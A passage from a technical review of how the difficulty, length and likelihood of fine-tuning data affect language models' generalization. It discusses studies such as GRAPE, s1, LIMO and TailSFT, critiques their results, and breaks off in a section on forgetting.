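Kordi and colleagues think that earlier work overestimated transfer because it relied on human judgements of difficulty, which the correlations given earlier show are poor predictors of what is hard for a model. For example, a third-grade ARC question that asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest tenth for models. An "easy" training set chosen by school grade therefore contains some questions that are hard for models, and a model trained on it has already practised on part of the difficulty range meant to be held out for the test. Splitting the data into two or three groups instead of ten also keeps the training and test difficulties closer together.

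This can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also found high SGRs when they measured difficulty by the losses of smaller models. Ding and colleagues scored competition problems by the share of students who solved them, yet transfer still weakened as the difficulty gap between training and test problems grew. Human difficulty measures seem to work reasonably well when they are based on how people performed, and less well when they are labels such as school grade.

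The two studies also compare different things. An SGR of 96% means that easy examples helped nearly as much as hard ones, even if neither helped much. On ARC as a whole, ten random examples raised Llama-2-70B's accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8%, so easy examples had only a few points to recover. The later study's finding of almost no change on ARC is compatible with this, especially since instruction-tuned models gain less from examples of how to answer.

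The training also differed. Putting ten examples in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and 12 LoRA updates can't overwrite much of what it has learned. Kordi and colleagues updated every parameter of much smaller models for five passes through the data, which gives fine-tuning more opportunity to overwrite earlier learning. Their bins were also small, from about 76 questions for one benchmark to about 1,200 for another, and the amount of data affects which difficulty works best.

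### Solution length on three datasets

Liu and colleagues first split three datasets into equal thirds by the length of the reference solution in tokens, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third. They tested the models trained on the two mathematics datasets on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the models trained on the science dataset on MMLU.

| Dataset | Short solutions | Medium | Long |
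|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, 94,000 examples | 61.1 | **68.3** | 61.7 |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | **71.7** | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | **53.4** | 53.0 | 41.2 |

No single third of the data, divided by solution length, is best for every dataset. A bad choice lowers accuracy by 7 points for OpenR1-Math, less than 3 for OpenMath and 12 for OpenScience. However, the thirds aren't comparable between datasets, because a solution that counts as short in one may count as medium in another.

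A further experiment removed the shortest or longest 10% of solutions from OpenR1-Math training sets of different sizes. With little data, removing the longest solutions gave higher Math500 accuracy than training on the full set, while removing the shortest helped little. With more data, removing the shortest solutions helped and removing the longest hurt. A study that used only one training-set size could therefore have favored removing either the longest or the shortest solutions, depending on that size.

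### The grid of size and difficulty

To separate the two factors, Liu and colleagues divided 3.2 million OpenMath examples into seven ranges of solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each range they drew training sets of eight sizes, from 1,000 to 128,000 examples. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math for one pass on each set and averaged their accuracy on Math500, the 2024 AIME competition and Minerva Math. They report each result as a gain over the base model.

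At a fixed training-set size, accuracy rose with solution length up to a peak and then fell. At a fixed solution length, accuracy rose with the number of examples and then levelled off, sooner for short solutions than for long ones. The peak moved toward longer solutions as the training set grew. The 7B model benefited from a wider range of lengths than the 1.5B model did. The same general pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-3B trained on OpenMath, and in the 1.5B Qwen model trained on science questions and tested on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

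In a plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Liu and colleagues explain that easier examples often work better with limited data because the model can learn them reliably. "Limited data" here means few examples. An example from the top range has at least 16 times as many tokens as one from the bottom range, so training sets with equal numbers of examples require very different amounts of computing. A fixed computing budget would cover at least 16 short solutions for every one of the longest, but the grid includes no direct comparison of these options. Larger training sets also get more updates. With one pass through the data and batches of 64, 1,000 examples give 16 updates and 128,000 give 2,000.

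### Arithmetic with a known number of steps

A real solution can be long because the problem is hard or because the writer was verbose. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with their arithmetic problems, generated by a program called iGSM. One problem states how many calculators and hole punchers certain backpacks hold, with each number depending on others, and asks for one of the totals. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 8 × 7 is 10. The model must work out which quantities matter and compute them in the right order.

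They first taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the task with 2,000 problems at each level from two to six operations, and made a stronger version with problems of up to eight. They then fine-tuned each of these two base models on problems that all had the same number of operations, varying that number and the size of the training set. The test had 50 problems at each level from two to twenty operations, and they averaged results over three random seeds.

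The patterns from real data appeared again, more clearly. The best number of training operations was intermediate, and it was higher with more data and with the stronger base model. A developer who copies a difficulty threshold from a study that used a different model or far more data may therefore pick the wrong problems.

Scores at separate test levels suggest why. With the stronger base model and 5,000 or 10,000 training problems, training on six-operation problems improved accuracy on easy tests and lowered it on hard ones. With too little data, training on very hard problems lowered accuracy at every level, including levels the base model had already learned. The training loss had stopped falling, so the model had fitted its training problems without learning a method that worked on new ones. Accuracy on hard tests began to improve as the number of hard training problems grew.

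### The two gaps

Liu and colleagues explain these patterns with the generalization and extrapolation gaps introduced earlier, which add up to the difference between training loss and test loss. If the loss is 0.10 on the training problems, 0.25 on new ones with six operations and 0.60 on the full test, the generalization gap is 0.15 and the extrapolation gap is 0.35.

In one account, training on easy data leads to a small generalization gap and a large extrapolation gap, while training on hard data does the opposite. Adding more data shrinks only the generalization gap, so hard problems become a better choice as the training set grows.

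They support this with a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of result from learning theory that limits how large the test loss can be. It treats the base model and the fine-tuned model as random draws from two distributions, π_pre and π_train, because training involves random choices. With n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{test}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}_{\text{train}}] + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\|\pi_{\text{pre}}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}} + C\cdot \mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})$$

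The left side is the expected loss on the test distribution, averaged over π_train. The first term on the right is the average loss on the training examples. C is the largest possible loss.

The square root is an upper bound on the generalization gap. This bound grows with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base distributions, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the model, and shrinks as n increases. The other quantities under the root matter little unless n or the KL divergence is small.

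The last term limits the extrapolation gap. Total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a loss always lies between 0 and C, switching distributions changes its average by at most C times this distance. Adding this limit to the standard bound for the training distribution gives the full result.

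The best difficulty can depend on n. As a made-up example, suppose that fitting easy data requires a KL divergence of 1,000 and fitting hard data requires 4,000, with δ = 0.05 and C = 1.

| Training examples | Square-root term, easy data | Square-root term, hard data | Extra cost of hard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 1.42 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

If harder training data also lowered the TV term by 0.4 and training losses were equal, the bound would be lower for easy data at 1,000 examples and for hard data at 10,000.

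### What the bound assumes

The theorem requires independent training examples, a π_pre that doesn't depend on them, and a loss with a fixed maximum C. The usual token loss grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero, so C has to be assumed for the models and data in question. The theorem also concerns loss, while the experiments measure accuracy.

The explanation needs two steps that the theorem doesn't supply. One is that harder data require a larger change to the base model. Liu and colleagues state that their proposition does not imply this, and they report no measurement of the KL term. The step is plausible, and it fits the idea that a stronger base model needs less change to learn the same problems.

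The other is that harder training data are closer to the test distribution. TV distance doesn't capture this in the arithmetic experiment, because the test has 19 equally common levels and each training set contains only one of them. The distance is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95, whether the training problems have six operations or fourteen. The last term of the bound is therefore the same in both cases, and so large that the bound allows nearly the maximum loss. TV distance counts twelve-step and two-step problems as equally different from fourteen-step ones, though a model may find one kind much harder than the other.

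Liu and colleagues also give a version that uses KL divergence instead of TV distance, and warn that it can become useless when the training data do not cover the test. Here the KL divergence is infinite. An upper bound can rise while the actual loss falls, so a bound with the right shape would not prove that the losses have that shape. The test scores at separate levels are better evidence for the two-gap account than the theorem.

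### Length, pass rate and mastery

An example's solution length doesn't depend on which model will train on it, so it isn't a direct measure of mastery. Liu and colleagues compared solution length with the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct over 32 attempts and found that problems with longer solutions had lower pass rates. But the 72B model could use tools, and it is 48 times as large as the smaller of the two models they trained. That 1.5B model might never solve a problem that the 72B model solves 90% of the time.

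They also repeated the grid for the 1.5B model with two other measures of difficulty. When difficulty was measured by how often the 72B model failed a problem, the best problems for small training sets were those it failed less than 25% of the time, which was the easiest of the four groups rather than an intermediate one. For large sets, the best problems were those it failed 25–50% of the time.

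The second measure of difficulty, the base model's loss on the reference solution, is closer to a measure of mastery. Losses ranged from 0.4 to 2.2, and the best range was 0.6–0.8 for small training sets and 1.2–1.4 for large ones. The shift toward harder data therefore doesn't depend on measuring difficulty by length. Still, loss also reflects wording, and problems were not sorted by how often the base model solved them, so the results can't show whether examples it always fails become useful in large enough numbers.

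### Discarding what the model already solves

Two well-known datasets of about 1,000 problems seem to contradict the advice to use easier problems when data are scarce. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions, mostly mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace and a solution for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. They then discarded every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered correctly, which left 24,496. They planned to fine-tune the 32B model, so this step directly removed problems it had already mastered. They chose 1,000 of the remaining questions from across 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer reasoning traces.

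For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve in a few attempts. Of the rest, they kept problems on which much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, also had low success rates. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems.

Fine-tuning on the s1 data raised the 32B model's accuracy from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, from 84.0% to 92.6% on Math500 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. The difficulty filter may not explain these gains, because the model also learned to write long reasoning traces like Gemini's. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, only for trace length or only for diversity gave much lower accuracy on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues report an average drop of around 30% on this 30-problem test. The random set lacked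 both the difficulty filter and the spread over subjects, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing solved problems. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000.

In *LIMO*, the model trained on 817 problems scored 57.1% on AIME and had a reported advantage of 40.5 points on ten other benchmarks over models trained on 100 times as much data. This comparison is harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues also selected their solutions for quality, so the models differ in the solutions they learned from as well as in the difficulty of the problems.

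Both datasets include some problems that the model can solve. If each of the two Qwen models solves a problem half the time, and their answers are independent, there is a 25% chance that both fail on a single attempt and the problem is kept. If each solves it a fifth of the time, the chance is 64%. The s1 filter mostly removes mastered problems, while Lu and colleagues' filter removes problems that the model always fails, so a developer could apply both. The 32B model is also much stronger than the 1.5B and 7B models in the grid, and a stronger model should do best with harder problems. That may reconcile the results, though Liu and colleagues did not test a model of that size.

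Correct solutions may matter less here than expected. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the model to learn the reasoning process.

### Medium problems, then hard ones

He and colleagues sort problems by the base model's own pass rate and train first on the medium ones and then on the hard ones. They use two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and take all the training problems from GSM8K. Of the 7,473 problems, 1,988 were hard (a pass rate below 0.25) for the Qwen model and 1,185 for the Llama model.

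The first experiment compared training sets with equal numbers of solution tokens, at sizes from 200,000 to 1 million. Medium problems followed by hard ones gave the best average result, measured by how often at least one of eight answers was correct. Training only on hard problems improved the models least, and a random mixture of simple, medium and hard problems fell in between. The experiment did not test medium and hard problems in shuffled order, so the gain over the mixture could come entirely from leaving out the simple problems.

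They suspected that the hard problems were less of an obstacle than the solutions, which a larger model had written. Their remedy, Bridge, splits each solution into steps and rates each step in three ways. A judge model rates how much the rest of the solution depends on the step and how abruptly the step follows from the previous ones. The third rating is the small model's step loss, described earlier. Bridge shortens or drops unimportant steps, adds missing reasoning before abrupt ones and rewrites important steps that have a high loss. It also turns the rewritten steps into extra training examples. In one solution about how much water and soda someone drank, it cut the final check and rewrote the steps that set up and solved the equation.

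The table gives accuracy on the in-distribution test (GSM8K-Platinum) and average accuracy on four out-of-distribution tests. Two of these, MAWPS and SVAMP, contain simple word problems. The other two are Math500 and LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

| Training | Qwen, ID | Qwen, OOD | Llama, ID | Llama, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.7 | 37.8 | 30.5 | 12.6 |
| Mixture of all difficulties | 48.0 | 38.8 | 45.9 | 33.6 |
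| Medium | 48.1 | 39.7 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| Medium, then original hard | 48.8 | 40.4 | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Medium, then rewritten hard | 49.5 | 41.3 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Full method, with RL | 54.5 | 48.5 | 54.2 | 47.1 |

With SFT alone, training on medium and rewritten hard problems raises OOD test scores above those from training on the mixture, by 2.5 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama. Rewriting the solutions accounts for 0.9 and 1.8 of those points, or between a third and a half of the improvement, and the rest comes from choosing and ordering the problems. Most of the full method's further gain comes from later stages, which alternate reinforcement learning with SFT on corrected versions of the problems that the model still fails.

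Rewriting seems to matter more once those stages follow. When He and colleagues ran the full method for two rounds, the average over all five tests was 44.0% for Qwen and 40.2% for Llama with the original hard solutions, and 49.7% and 48.5% with rewritten ones. However, they don't report repeated runs, and the method is unstable. Qwen's average fell to 42.7% after a third round and 39.8% after a fourth, close to the base model's 39.4%.

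Some of the OOD gains probably come from changes in answer format. The Llama base model solved only 5.8% of the simple MAWPS problems before training on the mixture and 45.6% after. LogiQA questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%, but Qwen scored between 14% and 19% before the RL stage. A rise within that range more likely comes from answering in a form the grader accepts than from better logical reasoning.

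Math500 is the clearest test of transfer from easier to harder mathematics, and its scores changed least. Qwen scored 27.8% before training, 28.6% after training on the mixture, 30.0% after training on medium and hard problems with the original solutions, and 29.6% when the hard solutions were rewritten. Llama's scores were 22.6%, 24.2%, 24.4% and 25.2%, in the same order. Qwen solved two fewer of the 500 problems with the rewritten solutions than with the originals, and Llama solved four more.

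## Choosing answers the base model finds likely

He and colleagues kept their hard problems and rewrote the solutions to suit a small model. An easier way to do something similar is to collect several correct answers to each prompt and use the base model's loss to choose among them. This doesn't change the prompt's mastery tier, because the pass rate is the same whichever answer serves as the reference. It changes only how well the reference wording matches what the model would have written.

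### GRAPE's rule

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, call their version GRAPE. It works as follows.

1. For each prompt, gather candidate answers from existing datasets, or sample new ones from several models.
2. Run the base model once over each candidate and compute the probability it gives to that answer.
3. Keep the most probable answer to each prompt and run ordinary SFT.

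GRAPE never discards a prompt, so it doesn't shift the training set toward easier questions. In the method section of *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang and colleagues rank candidates by the probability of the whole answer, but in the conference abstract they describe a normalised probability. The difference matters when the candidates vary in length. Here are three correct answers to "What is 15% of 80?", with invented probabilities.

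| Answer | Tokens | Probability of the whole answer | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12. | 2 | 0.150 | 0.39 |
| 15% of 80 is 12. | 7 | 0.131 | 0.75 |
| 80 × 3/20 is 12. | 8 | 0.0016 | 0.45 |

The two tokens of the first answer have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.60. In the second answer, six tokens have 0.80 and one has 0.50. In the third, seven tokens have 0.70, but the "3" has only 0.02 because the model rarely converts 15% to 3/20. Ranking by whole-answer probability selects the first answer, "12.", while ranking by length-normalised likelihood selects the second, the full sentence.

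### GRAPE on reasoning problems

Zhang and colleagues first tested GRAPE on UltraInteract, a dataset of about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic prompts with over 280,000 answers. They sampled many more answers from six larger models and filtered them by final answer. For each base model, they then selected as many answers per prompt as the original dataset contained. The table shows average accuracy over six coding and mathematics benchmarks after one epoch.

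| Training answers | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 45.1 |
| All from Llama-3.1-405B | 32.7 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 39.4 |
| Most likely (GRAPE) | 36.3 | 41.5 | 24.1 | 56.7 |

All four models did better after training on GRAPE's answers than on the strongest teacher's. However, the size of Qwen's gain over the original dataset is doubtful. After training on that dataset, its two scores on TheoremQA, a set of difficult mathematics questions, are 14.6 and 10.5. These are identical to Llama-3.2-3B's, which may be a copying error. Without TheoremQA, the gain falls from 11.6 points to 7.4.

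Zhang and colleagues don't label any of these tests out-of-distribution. MATH is probably in-distribution, because they list UltraInteract among the datasets that reuse training problems from sources such as MATH and GSM8K. GSM-Plus (a harder variant of GSM8K) and TheoremQA differ from the training data by having harder problems. All four models scored higher on GSM-Plus when trained on GRAPE's selection than on the original dataset, by 1 to 8 points depending on the model and the answer format. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for the base models, so we can't tell how much of this advantage comes from GRAPE improving the models more and how much from it harming them less.

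### Random answers to the same prompts

A second experiment includes a random control of equal size. Zhang and colleagues combined the published post-training data of two open model projects, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, and found 350,400 prompts with at least two different answers. The scores below are averages across tests of chat, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Training answers | Number | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
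|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| From the original SFT data | 350,400 | 30.5 | 24.9 | 43.4 |
| Random | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| All candidates | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Most likely (GRAPE) | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

(The published table labels the first row "Highest", but GRAPE has its own row, so this is presumably the least-likely control that the text describes.)

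GRAPE beats random selection by 2.4 to 3.9 points overall. The gain is 4.0 to 4.6 points on MATH, but only 0.2 to 1.4 on MMLU's exam questions and −0.1 to 2.3 on BBH's mixed reasoning tasks. MMLU and BBH are the most plausible out-of-distribution tests here, though such a broad training mixture may contain similar questions. The advantage of choosing likely answers is therefore well supported overall, but weak on the tests furthest from the training data.

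Even choosing randomly among the candidates beats using the original SFT answers by 2 to 3 points. The other candidates came from preference data, in which the developers had marked one answer as better than another. An answer's source therefore matters about as much as its likelihood, and GRAPE may have gained partly by choosing more answers from the better source.

Zhang and colleagues removed this possibility in a smaller test. They sampled ten answers per prompt from a single teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and kept the one that was most likely under Mistral-7B. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges chat replies, a model trained on the selected answers won 33.1% of comparisons, while one trained on an existing set of the same teacher's answers won 24.3%. Correcting for the judge's preference for long replies changed the scores to 28.1% and 25.8%, so most of the raw gain may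 come from longer replies. A chat test is also weak evidence about OOD reasoning.

Training on answers that are too likely can also lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained base models on answers sampled from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, average accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower than with the original UltraInteract answers. They attribute the drop to the lack of variety in such answers.

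The GRAPE paper attributes the method's success to likely answers keeping the model close to its pretrained state, but its measurements offer little support for this. Training moved Mistral-7B's parameters a distance of 8.006 with the most likely answers and 8.029 with the least likely, a difference of 0.3%. For each of the other two models, the difference was less than 0.5%. Parameter changes of similar size can still affect behaviour differently, but their size doesn't explain a 5- or 6-point gap in accuracy.

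### Perplexity across whole datasets

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with more than 1,000 fine-tuned models, seems to support the same preference. Its main results cover ten base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1,000 examples from each of ten English datasets and tested on 12 benchmarks. The lower a dataset's perplexity under a base model, the more that model tended to improve. Perplexity predicted the improvement better than the dataset's length or its similarity in topic to the test.

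These gains are measured against the base model, a comparison Zhang and colleagues do not report. Harada and colleagues don't separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution tests, but most of their pairings of training data and benchmark involve some shift, such as training on mathematics and testing on code. Training in English also improved scores on Chinese and Japanese versions of MMLU. A few pairings are in-distribution because the FLAN training dataset draws on BoolQ and NaturalQuestions, two of the benchmarks.

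But a correlation across datasets can't show that choosing low-perplexity examples within a dataset helps. Suppose training on a set of chat replies with a perplexity of 3 raises a model's score by 4 points, while training on a set of one-word answers with a perplexity of 12 lowers it by 2. The lower-perplexity set gives the better result, but the cause could be that one-word answers teach the model to reply too briefly. Keeping only the most predictable half of either set might then change nothing. Something similar may have happened with FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks such as yes/no questions, which lowered most scores. With only ten datasets, a few unusual ones can produce much of the correlation.

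### Longer training and larger models

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) argues that GRAPE's rule stops working for larger models trained for long enough. Two teacher models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, answered the roughly 12,000 problems in a MATH training set. Dang and colleagues then fine-tuned each of five smaller student models on either the most likely or the least likely answer to every problem, updating all the parameters for five epochs and saving four checkpoints per epoch.

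Only one of the ten tests, MATH500, comes from the same source as the training data, so the other nine count as out-of-distribution. Most of the nine contain mathematics from other competitions and exams, including Chinese ones, and GPQA contains science questions. The table shows the number of tests on which each choice of answers gave the higher score.

| Student | One epoch: likely – unlikely | Five epochs: likely – unlikely |
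|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 – 0 | 9 – 0, one tie |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10 – 0 | 10 – 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 – 0 | 6 – 3, one tie |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 – 0, two ties | 3 – 6, one tie |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 – 1 | 1 – 9 |

After one epoch of training, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, students do better with likely answers in almost every case. After five epochs, the two largest students do better with unlikely answers. This resembles the earlier finding that harder data help when the training set is larger.

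Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which teacher and student are linear classifiers with weights w* and w₀. After unlimited training, the student's weights are

$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P\,(w_* - w_0)$$

where P keeps only the part of the gap between teacher and student that the training data reveal. If w₀ is (0, 0), w* is (2, 3) and the data vary only along the first axis, the student ends at (2, 0). A student that can change only its second weight learns nothing from the same data. This makes it plausible that small models can't use some of what a teacher's answers contain. But the likelihood of an answer appears nowhere in the formula, and a result about unlimited training can't explain why likely answers win early.

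### How solid the reversal is

Each five-epoch score is the best of 20 checkpoints, chosen separately for each test, so no single model achieves all ten scores. This selection favours runs whose scores fluctuate more, especially on small tests. AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and the 8B student wins there by 13 problems to 12. When it trained on likely answers, its AIME score varied between 8 and 12 problems across checkpoints. Its win on the 40-problem AMC test is also by one problem.

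The count of nine wins for the 8B student doesn't match the checkpoint scores in the appendix, where unlikely answers win only six times. On Kaoyan, a Chinese exam, the main results show 69.9% for likely answers and 71.9% for unlikely ones, but the appendix has them reversed.

Comparing the last checkpoints avoids choosing the best one. The ten tests contain 2,233 problems in total. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers.

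| Student, after five epochs | Likely answers | Unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,136 | 1,127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,552 | 1,592 |

The 7B student shows no reversal. Dang and colleagues note that its average score was higher with unlikely answers at only 5 of the 20 checkpoints, and they describe it as a transitional case. For the 8B student, unlikely answers keep a lead of 40 problems, or 1.8 percentage points, and they lead on average at every checkpoint from epoch 2.25 onward. The appendix gives a best average of 70.7% for unlikely answers and 66.6% for likely ones, but the ten scores behind the 70.7% figure have a mean of only 68.8%, so the gap is about 2 points instead of 4.

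It is harder to tell whether size causes the reversal, because the five students come from two generations of Qwen models, and some had extra training on instructions or mathematics. The fairest comparison among them is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and only the 8B model shows the reversal. Dang and colleagues also tested two Llama models. Llama-3.2-3B did better with likely answers on nine of ten tests. Llama-3.1-8B did better with unlikely answers at 16 of 20 checkpoints, though its best average with unlikely answers was only 20.9%, against 20.1% with likely ones. Both comparisons are consistent with an effect of size, but the larger models are also better at mathematics, and a small model with strong mathematical training might behave like them.

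Likelihood may also be a proxy for which teacher wrote the answer. A Qwen student probably assigns higher likelihood to Qwen's wording than to Gemma's, so the unlikely answers could be mostly Gemma's. Dang and colleagues report that unlikely answers moved the 3B and 7B students closer to Gemma's distribution, as one would expect if Gemma wrote most of them, but they don't break the selected answers down by teacher. Choosing among several answers from one teacher, as Zhang and colleagues did in their AlpacaEval test, would separate the effect of likelihood from the effect of the teacher.

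The comparison also lacks a random control and a score for the untrained 8B student, so it doesn't show whether training on unlikely answers improved the student on the nine shifted tests or only harmed it less than training on likely ones. The 1.5B student was scored before training, and its average rose from 0.6% to 21.3% within a quarter of an epoch of training on likely answers. Such a fast gain mostly reflects learning how to present an answer.

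### Success in one attempt and in sixteen

All of these accuracies describe how often a model's single answer is correct. A model can also make several attempts, and a training method that helps with one measure may hurt the other. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Take two models and a test with two problems.

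| Model | Pass rate, problem 1 | Pass rate, problem 2 | Average success, first attempt | Average success, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 48% | 57% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 40% | 91% |

Model A is better for a user who wants one answer, but Model B is a better starting point for reinforcement learning because GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. Raising the pass rate on problem 1 from 0.70 to 0.95 hardly changes the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Raising it on problem 2 from 0.01 to 0.10 increases that chance from 15% to 81%.

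### TailSFT

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to produce models more like B. Before training, the method records the base model's loss on every reference answer. At each step, it computes the current losses for a small batch and updates the model without the answers whose loss has fallen most since the start. If a batch has four answers and the method drops a quarter of them, it leaves out the one with the largest fall.

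| Answer | Loss before training | Current loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

TailSFT drops the answers whose loss has fallen most during fine-tuning. It doesn't drop answers with a very low initial loss, which the base model had already mastered, because their loss can't fall far enough. A filter on current loss can drop those answers. Each TailSFT decision applies to one step only, so a dropped answer can return later.

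Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of an answer after the model has learned it. This makes the model more consistent on similar problems, which helps on the first attempt, but it takes probability from other answers, some of which may be the right approach to a different problem. TailSFT stops earlier, so these alternatives stay more likely. Malladi and colleagues showed this tradeoff on an artificial path-finding task where each problem had eight valid routes but only one counted as correct. Ordinary SFT succeeded most often on the first attempt, while TailSFT and two simpler loss filters did much better within eight attempts, with TailSFT slightly behind the simpler filters.

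They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model on one mathematics dataset and three coding datasets. Success within 16 attempts was higher than with ordinary SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test. First-attempt success was higher in nine and lower in the other nine. These are the results for five of the combinations, in percent.

| Test (training data) | First attempt: base / SFT / TailSFT | 16 attempts: base / SFT / TailSFT |
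|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (BigCode) | 36.8 / 53.0 / 51.4 | 75.9 / 74.7 / 78.8 |
| HumanEval+ (OpenCodeInstruct) | 32.9 / 54.8 / 51.9 | 79.3 / 86.0 / 83.2 |
| CruxEval-I (Magicoder) | 25.7 / 28.5 / 26.5 | 70.5 / 59.8 / 68.1 |
| CruxEval-O (Magicoder) | 4.2 / 12.9 / 16.2 | 32.1 / 38.1 / 47.9 |
| AIME 2022–2025 (OpenMathInstruct-2) | 5.2 / 3.7 / 4.0 | 20.9 / 15.2 / 18.3 |

Malladi and colleagues don't label any test as out-of-distribution. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ are the closest to in-distribution, because the model writes short programs, like those in the training data. CruxEval changes the task, because the model has to work out a program's input or output instead of writing the program. AIME is a shift toward harder problems.

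On CruxEval-O, one of the shifted tests, TailSFT beat the base model by 9 to 16 points within 16 attempts, depending on the training data. On CruxEval-I, it recovered much of what ordinary SFT had lost but stayed below the base model with two of the three datasets. TailSFT beat ordinary SFT in all six CruxEval comparisons by more than the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. On AIME, it scored 2.6 points below the base model, compared with 5.7 points below for ordinary SFT.

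The benefit carried over to reinforcement learning. After GRPO, models that started from TailSFT had higher first-attempt success in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. Four of these tests match the problems used for GRPO. On the fifth, AIME, the lead was 1.2 points.

Part of TailSFT's advantage on code may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. On MBPP+, the main comparison for BigCode and Magicoder uses a higher rate for ordinary SFT than for TailSFT. When the rates are equal, TailSFT's BigCode gain within 16 attempts falls from 4.1 points to 2.1. Ordinary SFT at the lowest rate did even better.

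| MBPP+ result | BigCode, first attempt | BigCode, 16 attempts | Magicoder, first attempt | Magicoder, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, highest rate (main comparison) | 53.0 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary SFT, middle rate | 52.6 | 76.7 | 55.0 | 75.1 |
| TailSFT, middle rate (main comparison) | 51.4 | 78.8 | 54.6 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary SFT, lowest rate | 47.5 | 79.5 | 53.1 | 80.7 |

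A developer who cares only about success within 16 attempts could therefore do at least as well on this test by training on all the data with a lower learning rate. TailSFT loses less first-attempt success than that approach, by 4 points for BigCode and 1.5 for Magicoder. The GRPO runs on code started from the models in the main comparison, so the learning rate may also explain part of the lead of the runs that started from TailSFT. In the mathematics experiments, TailSFT and ordinary SFT used the same learning rate.

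## Unlikely tokens and abilities outside the fine-tuned task

Fine-tuning a model on Python exercises can make it worse at arithmetic and science questions. Several research groups attribute this decline to individual training tokens to which the base model assigns a low probability. They keep every training example but remove those tokens from the loss or give them less weight.

Estimates of the losses differ widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 percentage points in general capabilities. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models trained in commonly used ways with their starting checkpoints, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. They count each question separately. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80%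 to 70% because 15% of the answers change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right. Forgetting is then 15%, although accuracy fell by only 10 points. They also subtract the share expected from lucky guesses. With k options and accuracies a₁ before and a₂ after training, it is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_1}{k-1}\,(1-a_2)$$

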